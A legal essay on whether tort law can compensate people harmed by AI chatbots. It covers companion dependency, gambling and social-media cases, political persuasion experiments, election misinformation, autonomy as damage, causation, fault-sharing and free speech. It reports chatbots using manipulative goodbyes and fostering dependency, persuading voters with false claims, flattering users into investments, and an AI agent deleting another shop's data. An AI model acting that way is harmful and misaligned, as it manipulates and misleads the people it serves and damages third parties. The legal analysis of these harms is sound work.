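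The tort that comes closest to covering lost relationships is alienation of affections, which survives in a few American states, including North Carolina. It allows a husband or wife to sue an outsider who maliciously destroyed the love in their marriage. A chatbot user's spouse might conceivably sue on this basis, but the user could not, and the tort does not cover lost friendships.

Claims for lost skills have a better precedent in *Phelps v Hillingdon* (2000). An educational psychologist employed by a council failed to notice that a pupil was dyslexic, and the pupil left school barely able to read. The House of Lords accepted that a lower level of achievement, leading to lower earnings, could count as damage. A company that supplied a school with a tutoring chatbot might owe the pupils a similar duty of care. The case is less helpful to an adult who uses a virtual friend, because the company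 that offers it has not taken charge of the adult's education.

The law compensates the same losses if they follow from an injury. If a careless driver gave the companion user a brain injury, and the user then lost friends, gave up the course and could no longer follow a conversation, an English judge would take all of this into account. Part of the award would be for "loss of amenity", meaning the loss of things that make life enjoyable, and part for lost earnings. The companion user has lost many of the same things, but a judge cannot count them without an injury.

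### Gamblers who sued

Gambling is the closest precedent, because a company profits from a habit the customer cannot easily control. But gamblers lose large sums of money, which are much easier to measure than lost friendships.

Graham Calvert began betting by telephone with the English bookmaker William Hill in May 2006. In June he told the company that he had a serious gambling problem and asked it to exclude him from telephone betting for six months, according to the New Law Journal's *Law reports* (2009). The company agreed but did not enforce the ban. He lost about £2 million in the second half of the year.

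Calvert argued that William Hill should have protected him because it knew about his gambling problem and had a responsible gambling policy. The High Court rejected this wide duty. According to Inner Temple Library's digest, *Calvert v William Hill Credit Ltd* (2008), the court accepted a narrower duty to take reasonable care to exclude him, because the company had promised to do so. The law firm CMS's account, *Calvert v William Hill Credit Ltd*, explains that William Hill had breached this duty but owed nothing because Calvert would have ruined himself anyway. The Court of Appeal agreed that he would probably have placed the bets with other bookmakers.

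If the companion user had asked the company to lock the app after an hour a day, and the company had agreed, it would probably owe a similar duty in England. It would then argue that the user would simply have gone to another chatbot. This argument is weaker than William Hill's, because a bet on a given horse is much the same with any bookmaker, while a companion chatbot has a particular personality and a memory of months of conversation.

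The legal scholar Mark Stiggelbout argues that losses a claimant would have suffered anyway should affect the amount of damages, and that judges should carefully compare the real losses with the hypothetical ones. On this approach, if a user spent five hours a day on a chatbot and would have spent two on a less insistent one, the company would be liable for the other three. This helps the user only if the law counts lost hours as damage.

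A company may also say that it did not know the user was dependent. In *Lee Paul Gibson v TSE Malta LP (t/a Betfair)* (2025), a landlord had lost over £1.4 million on a betting exchange in ten years. He told Betfair that he was a multi-millionaire, showed it evidence of his property portfolio and hid his gambling problem. The trial judge found that Betfair neither knew nor should have known about the problem, and the Court of Appeal dismissed Gibson's appeal. Clifford Chance's briefing on the case (2025) advises that gambling companies have to intervene only if they have actual or constructive knowledge of problem gambling. Users of companion chatbots are often much more open than Gibson and may have told the chatbot about every cancelled dinner, but a court would still have to decide whether the company knows what is in its logs.

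Harry Kakavas, the gambler in the High Court of Australia case *Kakavas v Crown Melbourne Limited* (2013), lost a much larger sum. He lost 20.5 million Australian dollars in 14 months playing baccarat at Crown's Melbourne casino, which had offered him rebates on his losses and travel on its corporate jet. In the High Court, he argued unconscionable conduct rather than negligence. The rule against unconscionable conduct bars a company from knowingly exploiting a customer whose special disadvantage seriously impairs their judgement, and a company that breaks it may have to return what it gained.

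All seven judges rejected Kakavas's claim. He might have been unable to stop once he was at the table, but he had repeatedly decided to return to the casino while he was away from it. The court also required proof that Crown actually knew about his disadvantage or had deliberately ignored it, and Crown's staff had seen him as a successful businessman. The court endorsed the trial judge's view that there is "no general duty upon a casino to protect gamblers from themselves".

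The ruling leaves some room for other claimants. The judges said that a casino might victimise a gambler who was drunk, adolescent or incompetent. A law firm's note on Mondaq suggests that a claim could succeed if the compulsion was continuous and the company knowingly took advantage of it.

A companion user could argue that someone with a phone has less chance to decide calmly than a gambler who has to travel to a casino in another city, particularly if the app sends messages during the day. The judges also thought it important that a casino and a gambler openly try to take each other's money, so Crown had done nothing "surreptitious". Replika, by contrast, advertises itself as "the AI companion who cares". But even if the user won, the company would only have to return its gains, which might be a year's subscription.

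### The social media trials

Claimants have had more success against social media companies. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury awarded $6 million to a 20-year-old woman known as K.G.M. or Kaley in her negligence case against Meta and YouTube. Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026) reports that half was compensation and half was punitive damages. Kaley said she started using YouTube at six and Instagram at 11. Her lawyers blamed features such as infinite scroll, autoplay and constant notifications.

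Kaley testified that she had withdrawn from friends and family and struggled to concentrate at school, much as the companion user might. But she also said she had developed depression and body dysmorphia, a distressing preoccupation with supposed flaws in one's appearance. Because her compulsive use led to these further harms, the verdict does not show that a jury could compensate someone for lost time and friendships alone.

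The companies pointed to evidence that Kaley had been abused at home, and noted that her therapist had never recorded social media as a factor. The jurors only had to find that the platforms were a "substantial factor" in the harm, not the only cause. Kaley had also sued Snap and TikTok, which settled before the trial. Suing all four probably made it harder for any of them to argue, as William Hill had, that she would have come to the same harm on another company's platform.

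A judge refused in June to overturn the verdict. Meta appealed in July (ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026). A second trial began in October, with two claimants aged 18 and 16. They also alleged that addictive features had harmed their mental health (CBS News' *Jury selection begins in Meta and Snap trial*). Meta settled with the older claimant during jury selection, and Snap settled with both on 2 November (Law360's *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial*), so no second jury has given a verdict.

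The largest sums have gone to governments. A New Mexico jury imposed a $375 million penalty on Meta for misleading consumers, and in August a judge ordered it to pay another $567 million to address harm to young people. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* that the company also agreed to limit how long children can use Facebook and Instagram each day. The states did not have to prove that any particular child was ill. The daily limit also directly addresses lost time, for which no court has yet compensated a user.

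### When the company ends the relationship

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without warning. Some users grieved as if they had lost a friend or a partner, and within days the company restored the model for paying customers. It withdrew GPT-4o again in February 2026, with about two weeks' notice. De Freitas and colleagues mention a similar reaction after Replika stopped its chatbots from engaging in erotic roleplay.

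Claimants in California blame the same model, GPT-4o, for encouraging dependency. If judges compensated distress that falls short of an illness, OpenAI might have to pay some users because it kept GPT-4o available and others because it withdrew it. A company in that position might leave a harmful chatbot running to avoid the many claims that withdrawing it would bring.

One answer is to treat the pain of ending a dependency as part of the harm of causing it, like withdrawal symptoms from an addictive drug. A company that then withdrew the chatbot carefully would not commit a second wrong. It could give notice, let users keep a copy of their conversations and reduce access gradually, as doctors usually do with a long course of tranquillisers.

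This answer doesn't work for someone who talked to GPT-4o for half an hour a day and was happier for it. That person lost something valuable when OpenAI withdrew the model, but OpenAI hadn't wronged them by providing it. English law awards no compensation for grief at that loss, and a user would struggle to show that OpenAI had promised to keep a particular model available. In France grief can count as moral harm, but the user would still have to show that withdrawing the model was a fault.

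### Engagement as a design defect

Gordon-Tapiero, in *A Liability Framework for AI Companions*, proposes using product liability against companies that encourage dependency. She argues that an AI companion designed to maximise engagement and foster dependency, which can lead to addiction, could count as defectively designed. In her view, a company that knows its companion harms vulnerable users should at least warn them. She prefers product liability partly because judges could gradually work out what counts as a defect while people continue to benefit from AI companions.

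Her argument applies well to the manipulative goodbyes. A safer alternative clearly exists, because Flourish's goodbyes use none of the six tactics, and it is hard to name a benefit of the manipulative messages to the user.

But without an illness, the companion user could prove that all of these messages were defective and still recover nothing. Gordon-Tapiero's proposal would help users more when their dependency leads to an illness.

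The main objection to compensating users for dependency is that they value the features that create it. They like a companion that remembers their problems, sounds warm and is available at any hour. Gordon-Tapiero acknowledges that it can make them feel heard and less alone. If a company removed every feature that might encourage dependency, little of the product would remain, and adults can reasonably ask why a judge should decide how they spend their time.

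This objection is strong for warmth and memory but weak for manipulative goodbyes, which hold people who are trying to leave and are not enjoying themselves. Knox and colleagues similarly distinguish giving people what they want now from respecting what they want for themselves, and give the example of offering a cigarette to a smoker who hopes to quit. A company can seldom be sure which users hope to quit, but it could ask them by letting each user set a daily limit. If the company then carelessly failed to enforce a user's limit, that user could, in England, rely on the narrow duty in Calvert's case.

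## Changed beliefs and votes, and the loss of autonomy

The companion user has at least lost time and friends. The voter, who changed sides after one conversation, has no financial loss or illness to prove in court. The voter could have a claim only if the law treated wrongful persuasion as a harm in itself.

### Belief, judgment and action

Suppose a chatbot convinces a voter that the city's mayor closed two libraries, when the mayor closed none. The voter now has a false belief, even if they never act on it. Now suppose everything the chatbot wrote was true, but it kept bringing up the voter's fear of burglars until they stopped thinking about anything else. Even if the voter has no false beliefs, the chatbot has manipulated them by bypassing their judgment. In either case, the voter may then vote for the challenger or stay at home.

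Any of these can happen without the others. People make mistakes without being tricked, and a chatbot could frighten a smoker into correctly believing that cigarettes cause cancer. Tort law deals almost entirely with what happens after the act.

It is reasonable to argue that bypassing someone's judgment wrongs them whatever they do next. The legal philosopher Arthur Ripstein imagines a stranger who lets himself into your house while you are out, naps in your bed and leaves everything as it was. You are no worse off and may never find out, but he has wronged you, and a court would award you at least a token sum for trespass. It seems odd that he would need your permission to use your bed but not to bypass your judgment.

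However, the stranger entered the house on purpose, whereas we have assumed that nobody at the chatbot company wanted to change the voter's mind. The voter therefore has to sue for negligence, which requires proof of damage.

### How far a conversation moves people

Several large experiments have measured how much chatbots change political opinions. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*, tested 19 models on 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation, lasting nine minutes on average, in which a model argued for one side. Compared with a control group, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved people by nearly 12 points and Grok 3 by about 9. A month after conversations with GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the effect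 remained.

The models persuaded people mainly by giving them information. A model told to use facts and evidence was 27% more persuasive than one told only to be as persuasive as it could. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point. But the more persuasive settings also tended to produce more false claims. When GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its checkable claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of settings would move people by about 16 points, and that 30% of the model's claims would be inaccurate.

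The false claims do not seem to have caused the persuasion. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The voter could therefore have left the conversation with a false belief about libraries and a new preference for the challenger, without the belief having caused the preference.

Choices between candidates seem harder to change than opinions about policies. In a study published in *Nature* in December 2025, more than 2,000 Americans talked to a chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. After about six minutes, the chatbot supporting Harris had moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her (Bailey and Torres (2025), *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*). One in 21 people who had not planned to vote for Harris said they would, and the chatbot supporting Trump persuaded one in 35 (Briefly, *Chatbots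 Are Surprisingly Effective at Swaying Voters*). About a third of the effect remained a month later (Vargiu and Nai (2025), *AI chatbots can persuade voters*). David Rand, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that this was "not a huge effect" but substantially bigger than one would expect from campaign advertisements.

Nature Asia (2025) points out that the participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so the effect in a real campaign could be different. Someone who thinks they are looking up facts may be less on guard, but they may also ask one question and leave.

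*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found, across nearly 19,000 conversations, that AI models were more persuasive than every group of people tested, including professional canvassers and champion debaters. Among participants who had opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to a model, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human. But at a follow-up five to ten months later, the models' average effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

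It is less clear whether the models bypassed anyone's judgment. They sent long messages almost instantly, which may have left people little time to think of objections. Opinions that people form without much thought tend to fade faster, yet the models' effect lasted at least as well as the humans'. But participants could hardly tell true claims from false ones. Those who heard a larger share of false claims were barely more likely to feel lied to.

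A change in someone's opinion is also a poor predictor of what they will do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 people in which talking to a model made people more likely to sign a real petition, by an average of 12.8 percentage points in the first and 19.7 in the second. The instructions to the model that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures, and the effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause. If voting works the same way, a chatbot may affect an election mostly by getting people to vote without changing their opinions. A right to compensation for changed beliefs would not cover these people.

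These effects fade, but this is only partly reassuring, because a change of opinion that lasts a week can still affect a vote if the conversation takes place the weekend before the election.

### Wrong answers about how to vote

A chatbot can also keep someone from voting without changing their opinions. Before the American midterm elections of November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good tested seven AI products with common questions about 63 close races. Gardner (2026) reports in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* that 13.9% of the answers about voting logistics in an October sample were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% could have led someone to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. The error rate was one in three for Claude, one in four for Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT.

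Anthropic, which makes Claude, told NPR that some safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit replied that it had found comparable results on the ordinary website (McQue, 2026, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*). *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) had reported in September on a study in which nearly a third of the answers were incomplete or outdated, though an incomplete answer does not necessarily mislead anyone.

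Legal precedent supports compensation for a lost vote much better than for a changed opinion. In *Ashby v White* (1703), officials in Aylesbury turned away a qualified voter. The candidates he supported won anyway, but the House of Lords let him keep £5 in damages, because he had a right to vote and they had denied it. Later judges required proof that the official had acted maliciously, so the case does not help someone who missed an election because a chatbot, through carelessness, gave the wrong day. But *Ashby* does show that judges can treat a vote as valuable without asking whether it would have changed the result.

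### Autonomy as damage

The voter who changed sides did cast a vote, so the complaint must be about how the choice came about. The most ambitious version is that the chatbot damaged the voter's autonomy, meaning their ability to live by their own choices. One reason the law protects bodies and property is that people need them to live as they choose. It would then be strange to compensate someone for a dented car, which makes some choices harder, but not for interference with choice itself. Judges have also occasionally awarded money for the loss of a choice while refusing to compensate the financial loss. The cases that come closest are all about medical treatment.

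In *Rees v Darlington Memorial Hospital* (2003), a woman with very poor eyesight asked to be sterilised because she doubted she could look after a child. The surgeon was careless and she had a healthy son. The House of Lords refused, by four votes to three, to make the hospital pay towards bringing him up, but awarded her a fixed £15,000 on top of damages for the pregnancy and birth.

The majority disagreed about what the money was for, and the Singapore Court of Appeal (2017) later compared their reasons. Lord Bingham thought the mother had lost the chance to live as she had planned, but that the award recognised a wrong rather than compensating her. Lord Millett thought it did compensate her, for losing the freedom to limit the size of her family. Lord Scott put a value on the benefit she should have received from a careful operation. Only Lord Millett treated lost autonomy as damage, and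 he was writing about one specific freedom.

In *Chester v Afshar* (2004), a surgeon failed to warn a patient that an operation on her back carried a small risk of nerve damage, which then occurred. She could not show that she would have refused the operation, only that she would have had it later, at the same risk. Under ordinary legal principles, the missing warning had not caused her injury. A majority of the Law Lords awarded her damages anyway, because otherwise a patient's right to a warning would be worth very little. But the damages were for her physical injury. Lord Hoffmann, who dissented, saw some case for a modest award for the affront to her as a person, but rejected it because the amount was so hard to settle.

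The English Court of Appeal ruled directly on this question in *Shaw v Kovac* (2017). An 86-year-old man had died during an operation to which he had not given informed consent, and his daughter sought a separate sum for his lost autonomy. The court refused to recognise either a new ground of claim or a free-standing award, as Deka Chambers' *Can a failure to obtain informed consent to medical treatment amount to* (2017) explains. NHS Resolution contested this part of the claim because losing could have set a costly precedent for the health service, according to its *Case of note*. Weightmans' *No damages for loss of personal autonomy* says that patients can still recover something if knowing about the invasion of their autonomy made their suffering worse. That would only increase an award for some other injury, so it would not help the voter, who has no other injury.

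The fullest discussion is in *ACB v Thomson Medical* (2017), where a Singapore clinic fertilised a woman's egg with a stranger's sperm instead of her husband's. The judges rejected lost autonomy as a form of damage for three reasons, all of which apply to the voter.

People disagree about what autonomy is. Suppose a drug addict checks into a clinic and then demands drugs. On one view, the staff respect the addict's autonomy by giving them the drugs, and on another, by refusing. Similarly, one could say that a voter deceived by an AI chose freely because nobody stopped them from voting as they liked, or that the choice was not really theirs because, on reflection, they would want to vote on accurate information.

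Second, damage in negligence means being worse off, but interfering with someone's autonomy can leave them better off. The judges gave the example of forcing a passenger to wear a seat belt. An invented story about libraries might likewise have led the voter to choose the candidate who better matches their views on everything else.

The third objection, that almost any harm can be redescribed as lost autonomy, seems to me the most serious for chatbots. The companion user could claim for losing the power to stop, and the investor who was told only the truth could claim for three weeks of pressure from the chatbot. A deluded user without an illness could claim for months of living by someone else's idea. Claimants could then avoid every limit on compensation for economic loss and mental harm by describing their harm as lost autonomy.

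The Singapore judges still thought the mother had suffered a serious loss, which they called a loss of "genetic affinity" with her child. Viswanath notes in the Singapore Law Review that they valued it at 30% of the cost of raising the child. *Autonomy, Affinity and the Assessment of Damages* (Purshouse, 2017) agrees that the courts were right to reject claims for lost autonomy in both *ACB* and *Shaw*, because protecting autonomy would make the tort of negligence incoherent. *Negligence and Autonomy* (Nolan, 2022) also opposes a general claim, but accepts that it may be useful to recognise specific forms of lost autonomy as damage.

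Nolan's approach gives the voter the best chance, since a judge could in theory recognise a specific interest in choosing a candidate without interference. But the successful claimants in these cases were patients. A doctor or clinic had taken responsibility for their treatment, and carelessness had irreversible results for them, either a child or an injury. The voter can return to their earlier belief after reading one accurate article. Only the vote cannot be reversed, and in casting it the voter has exercised the right that *Ashby* protects.

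A fixed sum like the one in *Rees* could also add up to far more in chatbot cases. Failed sterilisations are rare and happen one at a time. If a chatbot gave 50,000 voters the same false story, £15,000 each would come to £750 million.

### The losing candidate and the electorate

Suppose the mayor loses by 300 votes out of 40,000. She has lost a salary and perhaps a career, which is much more tangible than the voter's loss. If the chatbot's story about the libraries damaged her reputation, she can sue for defamation, though such suits are difficult for public figures in the United States. But if the chatbot praised the challenger for reforms that never happened, it made no false statement about the mayor, so she has no defamation claim and her lost salary is pure economic loss.

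Courts sometimes award damages for a lost chance of winning. In *Chaplin v Hicks* (1911), a finalist in a contest for aspiring actresses recovered £100 because the organiser had not given her a fair opportunity to attend the last round. But she had a contract with the organiser, which the mayor does not have with the chatbot company.

Election law can give a losing candidate a new election, but not damages. In 2010 a British election court removed Phil Woolas, who had won a seat in Parliament by 103 votes, because his campaign had published false statements about his opponent's personal conduct. The opponent lost the new election and got no damages for the months without a seat. The court could unseat Woolas because he was personally responsible for the statements, but it is much harder to justify unseating a winner who had nothing to do with the chatbot that misled voters.

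The electorate's loss is the hardest to sue over. Suppose that 20,000 of the city's voters discussed the race with the chatbot and that one in a hundred switched from the mayor to the challenger as a result. Those 200 people changed the margin by 400 votes, enough to reverse the result and give everyone in the city a different mayor. Yet nobody who switched decided the election alone, the former mayor's other supporters were never deceived, and nearly half the city wanted the challenger all along and is happy with the outcome.

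A class action can combine many small losses into one large claim, but the law has to recognise each loss. Overpaying for a kettle qualifies, but a million people whose election was slightly less fair have no recognised losses to combine. The harm is also difficult to divide among them, because the fairness of an election belongs to the electorate as a whole.

American judges have strictly required a personal injury in constitutional cases. In *Gill v Whitford* (2018), voters complained that Wisconsin's legislature had drawn the state's electoral districts to favour one party. The US Supreme Court held that an interest in the overall make-up of the legislature was not enough to let an individual voter sue, and that each had to show an injury of their own, such as a diluted vote in their own district. Public nuisance law follows a similar principle. If someone blocks a public road, a public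 authority can act for everyone, but a private person can usually claim damages only for a loss different in kind from everyone else's. A public body is therefore the natural claimant when an electorate is misled, but tort damages are mostly designed for private claimants.

### Judging how people should be persuaded

The strongest reason to keep changed opinions out of tort law is that judges would otherwise have to decide which influences on belief are legitimate. People get their politics from parents, sermons, songs and friends who exaggerate. A campaign advertisement that plays sinister music over accurate crime figures may bypass a voter's judgment as effectively as a chatbot does. If the voter could sue over the chatbot, a judge would have to explain why the advertisement was acceptable, which would require a theory of how citizens ought to make up their minds. The Singapore judges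 thought that choosing between theories of autonomy was "neither possible nor is it the place of this court".

The problem is worse in politics than in medicine. Patients and doctors broadly agree on what patients should know before an operation, whereas political parties disagree about which facts matter and who counts as an expert. Many American states elect judges, so a judge who won with the help of one party's voters could have to decide whether the other party's voters had been properly persuaded. Even a sound ruling would look partisan to much of the public. Any constitutional protection for speech would be a separate obstacle.

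Judges could confine liability to false statements of checkable fact. They already decide what is true in defamation cases, and whether the mayor closed two libraries is no harder to establish than whether a film-maker has a criminal record. But if falsehoods are no more persuasive than truths, as the experiments suggest, this rule would leave most of the persuasion untouched. In Hackenburg and colleagues' comparison with human experts, the models made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. A company could avoid liability by making sure all 37 were true, even if they all favoured the same candidate.

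If judges find it too political to decide what counts as legitimate influence, AI developers will still decide it when they choose how their models discuss politics. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that developers could tilt a political contest by choosing which positions a model will argue for. It is uncomfortable to leave that decision to a few companies. However, a damages claim by one voter is a poor way to check it, because the judge would see a single conversation, while a bias towards one party may be visible only across thousands.

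The argument against judging influences is much weaker when a chatbot gets the date of an election wrong. A judge can check the date without a theory of how citizens should form opinions, and the person who went to the polls on the wrong day has lost a vote, something English judges were willing to value three centuries ago.

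## Free choice, free speech and proof as obstacles to a claim

The voter who changed sides has no claim because the law does not treat a changed belief as damage. People with a recognised injury can also go uncompensated. The Florida pastor who says that ChatGPT's advice led him to delay treatment had a pulmonary embolism, which any court would accept as an injury. OpenAI could argue that the delay was his decision, that the Constitution protects the advice as speech, or that he agreed to its terms of service. If one of these defences succeeds, he loses even if tort law recognises new kinds of damage.

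### When the claimant made the decision

A chatbot usually harms people through something they decide to do. The company can therefore argue that the decision broke the chain of causation, meaning that the decision, and not the company's carelessness, legally caused the loss. In *McKew v Holland* (1969), an employer's carelessness had left a man with a leg that sometimes gave way. He started down a steep staircase with no handrail, without waiting for help. His leg gave way, and he jumped and broke his ankle. The House of Lords held that the employer did not have to pay for the ankle because taking the stairs that way was unreasonable.

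A person's own decision does not break the chain of causation if the defendant had a duty to guard against it. In *Reeves v Commissioner of Police* (1999), police officers knew that a prisoner was a suicide risk but did not take proper precautions, and he killed himself. The police argued that he was sane and had acted deliberately. The House of Lords still found them liable, because a duty to prevent an act would be worthless if the act itself removed liability, but it halved the damages because he shared the responsibility. The chain also remains unbroken if the defendant's wrong impaired the person's judgment. In *Corr v IBC Vehicles* (2008), a factory accident left a man severely depressed, he took his own life almost six years later, and his employer had to compensate his widow.

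These cases should help users whom a chatbot has made seriously ill. They do less for the investor, who was an adult of sound mind throughout. The investor's own decision is an obstacle only when everything the chatbot said was true, because claims for deceit and negligent misstatement assume that the victim decided to act on the false statement.

The investor in the earlier example heard three weeks of praise and accurate information. The company would say that a well-informed adult freely chose to buy, and the investor would say that the flattery produced the choice. A judge cannot settle this by asking whether the choice was free, because that is what the two sides disagree about. Assuming that it was free rules out manipulation, and assuming that it was not decides causation against the company. The free-choice defense is circular because it excuses the company on the basis of a decision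 that the company is accused of producing.

A court could answer the free-choice objection by starting with the duty, as in *Reeves*. If a company must take care not to pressure users into rash investments, a user's rash investment cannot excuse it. But the claimant would have to establish that duty, and judges are reluctant to impose one for financial loss. A court could instead borrow the presumption from undue influence and make the company show that the user acted freely. That seems fair when the company designed the chatbot and holds the records, though it would find it hard to prove that a particular user was not swayed by praise.

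Experiments can avoid the philosophical question by comparing what people do with and without the manipulation, as the experiment on manipulative goodbyes did. But they are better at showing an effect on a group than on a particular person. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 people who discuss a fund with a neutral chatbot buy it, and 150 of every 1,000 who discuss it with a flattering one. If the flattery put nobody off, it caused 50 of the 150 purchases. Each buyer has only a one-in-three chance of being among those 50, and civil courts require a claimant to show that causation is more likely than not. Without other evidence, all 150 buyers would lose, and the company would pay nothing for the 50 purchases it caused. The flattery would have to more than double the number of buyers before any of them could prove causation from the statistics alone.

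English law sometimes relaxes the usual test of causation. According to Mishcon de Reya, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's final statement discusses "material contribution", which can apply when several parties each breach a duty and contribute to a single harm, but no one contribution was necessary or sufficient to cause it. Suppose the deluded user consulted three companies' chatbots, and false praise from any two would have caused the illness. Each company could say that the user would have fallen ill even without its chatbot. The taskforce sees no reason in principle why a court could not hold a company liable for a material contribution. Material contribution would not help the 150 buyers, none of whom can show that flattery contributed to their own purchase.

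A claim for failure to warn depends on what the claimant would have decided after a proper warning. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), Judge Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida noted that such a claim fails in Florida if the claimant did not read the existing warning or already knew the risk. The company wanted Megan Garcia to show that she had a habit of reading warnings or monitoring her son's devices. Conway required her only to allege that she would have kept him off the app if she had known the dangers.

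### Dividing the fault

A claimant may receive less money even if their decision did not break the chain of causation. In England, judges reduce damages for contributory negligence, meaning the claimant's own carelessness. The taskforce gives the example of a driver who follows an AI-planned route despite knowing that it passes significant hazards and that another route would avoid them. A manipulated user often does not know about the hazard, because the manipulation hides it. The deluded user might lose part of an award for ignoring a physicist's email, but only if someone in that state of mind could reasonably have been expected to believe it.

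Contributory negligence is no defence to deceit in England, so a person who foolishly believes a liar can recover the whole loss. If a carelessly built chatbot misleads a user but no human intended to deceive, the user may have a claim in negligence, but may recover only part of the loss if it was foolish to believe the chatbot.

American states use several rules, which can differ drastically. The table shows how three of them apply to a claimant who lost $100,000.

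| Claimant's share of the fault | Pure comparative negligence | Comparative negligence with a 50% bar | Contributory negligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $99,000 | $99,000 | $0 |
| 40% | $60,000 | $60,000 | $0 |
| 60% | $40,000 | $0 | $0 |

California uses the first rule, and a few states, including Virginia and Maryland, still use the last.

Jurors usually decide what percentage of the fault each party bears, and some of them want to blame the AI. In a November 2026 study, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues asked 199 Americans with university degrees to act as jurors in two of four invented cases, each involving a $100,000 loss. In one, a man with a kidney condition followed an AI-written diet plan from a friend, also fasted at the friend's suggestion, and ended up in hospital. In another, an AI agent that was supposed to fix a restaurant's website deleted a neighbouring shop's data.

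The participants first divided the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it and the AI itself. Of the 190 who passed the checks on both cases, 36% gave the AI some fault at least once. The researchers then told everyone that an AI is not a legal person and cannot be at fault, and asked them to divide the fault again among the other three.

Participants had given the AI a share of the blame in 97 verdicts. In 71 of these (73%), the victim, the user or both ended up with more blame than before, instead of the company absorbing the AI's whole share. This figure overstates the problem because it includes people who scaled up the other shares in proportion. For example, someone who had given 10% to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI might move to 12%, 47% and 41%. When these proportional increases are allowed for, there was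 still a shift in blame towards the victim or user in 26 of 95 verdicts (27%). One participant who had started with the shares in that example raised the victim's from 10% to 25% and cut the company's from 40% to 30%.

In the last stage, participants learned how their percentages would affect the money. Some learned a rule under which the payment changes abruptly at a cutoff, such as the 50% bar. They moved a verdict across the cutoff in only 10 of 258 cases, compared with 3 of 131 among participants who had not learned such a rule. In one of the ten, the participant cut the victim's share from 50% to 49%, just enough for the victim to be paid, and called it "a small adjustment".

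In all four cases the victim and the AI's user were different people, so the study did not test how jurors would treat someone whom a chatbot had manipulated. If the claimant is also the user, any blame that jurors shift to them in either role reduces their damages. But jurors might sympathise more with a user whom a chatbot had deceived than with one who had forwarded a diet plan. Nguyen and colleagues propose letting victims recover everything they are owed from any company or user who was careless with AI, even if others share the fault. That would help a victim whose neighbour cannot pay, but not a user whom the jury blames for their own loss.

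In California, AB 316, now section 1714.46 of the Civil Code, bars companies from using an AI's autonomy as a defence. The rule took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts. Business groups had feared that it would exclude all evidence of how an AI system had behaved. After amendments in September 2025, the law expressly lets defendants present evidence on causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people (California Legislature, *AB 316*, 2025).

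The bill's practical effect is small. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) found no example of a defendant who had won with this defence, and cited Air Canada's failed attempt to use it. One of the bill's supporters acknowledged that the bill would not make a claimant's case easier to prove. A company can still argue that the user made the decision.

### Whether a chatbot's words are speech

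The First Amendment limits private lawsuits as well as criminal laws, because a court that awards damages for someone's words uses state power against speech. American publishers have used this defense for decades. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms to decide what was safe to eat. A federal appeals court held that the publisher had no duty to check the book's accuracy. Judges have also rejected claims by a mother who blamed Dungeons & Dragons for her son's suicide, and by the families of three girls killed in a Kentucky school shooting, which the families blamed on video games, a film and websites.

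Free speech protection has limits. In *Weirum v. RKO* (1975), a Los Angeles radio station offered a prize to the first listener to reach a travelling disc jockey. Two teenagers raced to catch him and forced another car off the road, killing the driver. The California Supreme Court upheld the verdict against the station. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), the publisher of a manual for contract killers had to face a lawsuit after a murderer followed the manual. The publisher had conceded, for the purposes of that ruling, that it intended to help criminals.

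According to AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct*, Character Technologies argued in *Garcia* that courts had consistently dismissed claims over allegedly harmful speech, including speech that had allegedly led a minor to suicide. The company also argued that changing the chatbot would violate its users' right to receive speech.

Conway accepted that the company could rely on its users' rights, much as a beer seller was once allowed to challenge a law on behalf of young male customers. But the company also had to show that the chatbot's output was speech, and she thought it had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM" qualify. The company had compared its characters to those in video games, which the First Amendment protects because they communicate ideas. Conway doubted that anyone was communicating an idea through the chatbot. She relied on a 2024 opinion in which Justice Amy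 Coney Barrett asked whether a platform's owners make an expressive choice if they let a large language model decide which posts are hateful.

The free-speech organisation FIRE criticised the ruling in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), objecting that Conway had started by presuming that the output was not expressive and had not considered everyone whose rights were at stake. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, pointed out that she had limited her conclusion to "this stage" of the case. That seemed to invite the company to try again later, but the settlement ended that possibility.

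The critics are right that sentences written by software are still sentences, and people have an interest in reading them. But a company that denies deceit because nobody intended a chatbot's words is in an awkward position if it also argues that those words are somebody's expression. An argument based on users' right to read the words avoids this problem, though it is less persuasive when the person suing is the user who received them.

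Even if judges decide that AI output is speech, some claims will survive, because American law already allows liability for fraud, defamation and some business information given carelessly. The investor who was told that a fund was guaranteed would have a much better chance than the deluded user, whose complaint is largely about praise and opinion.

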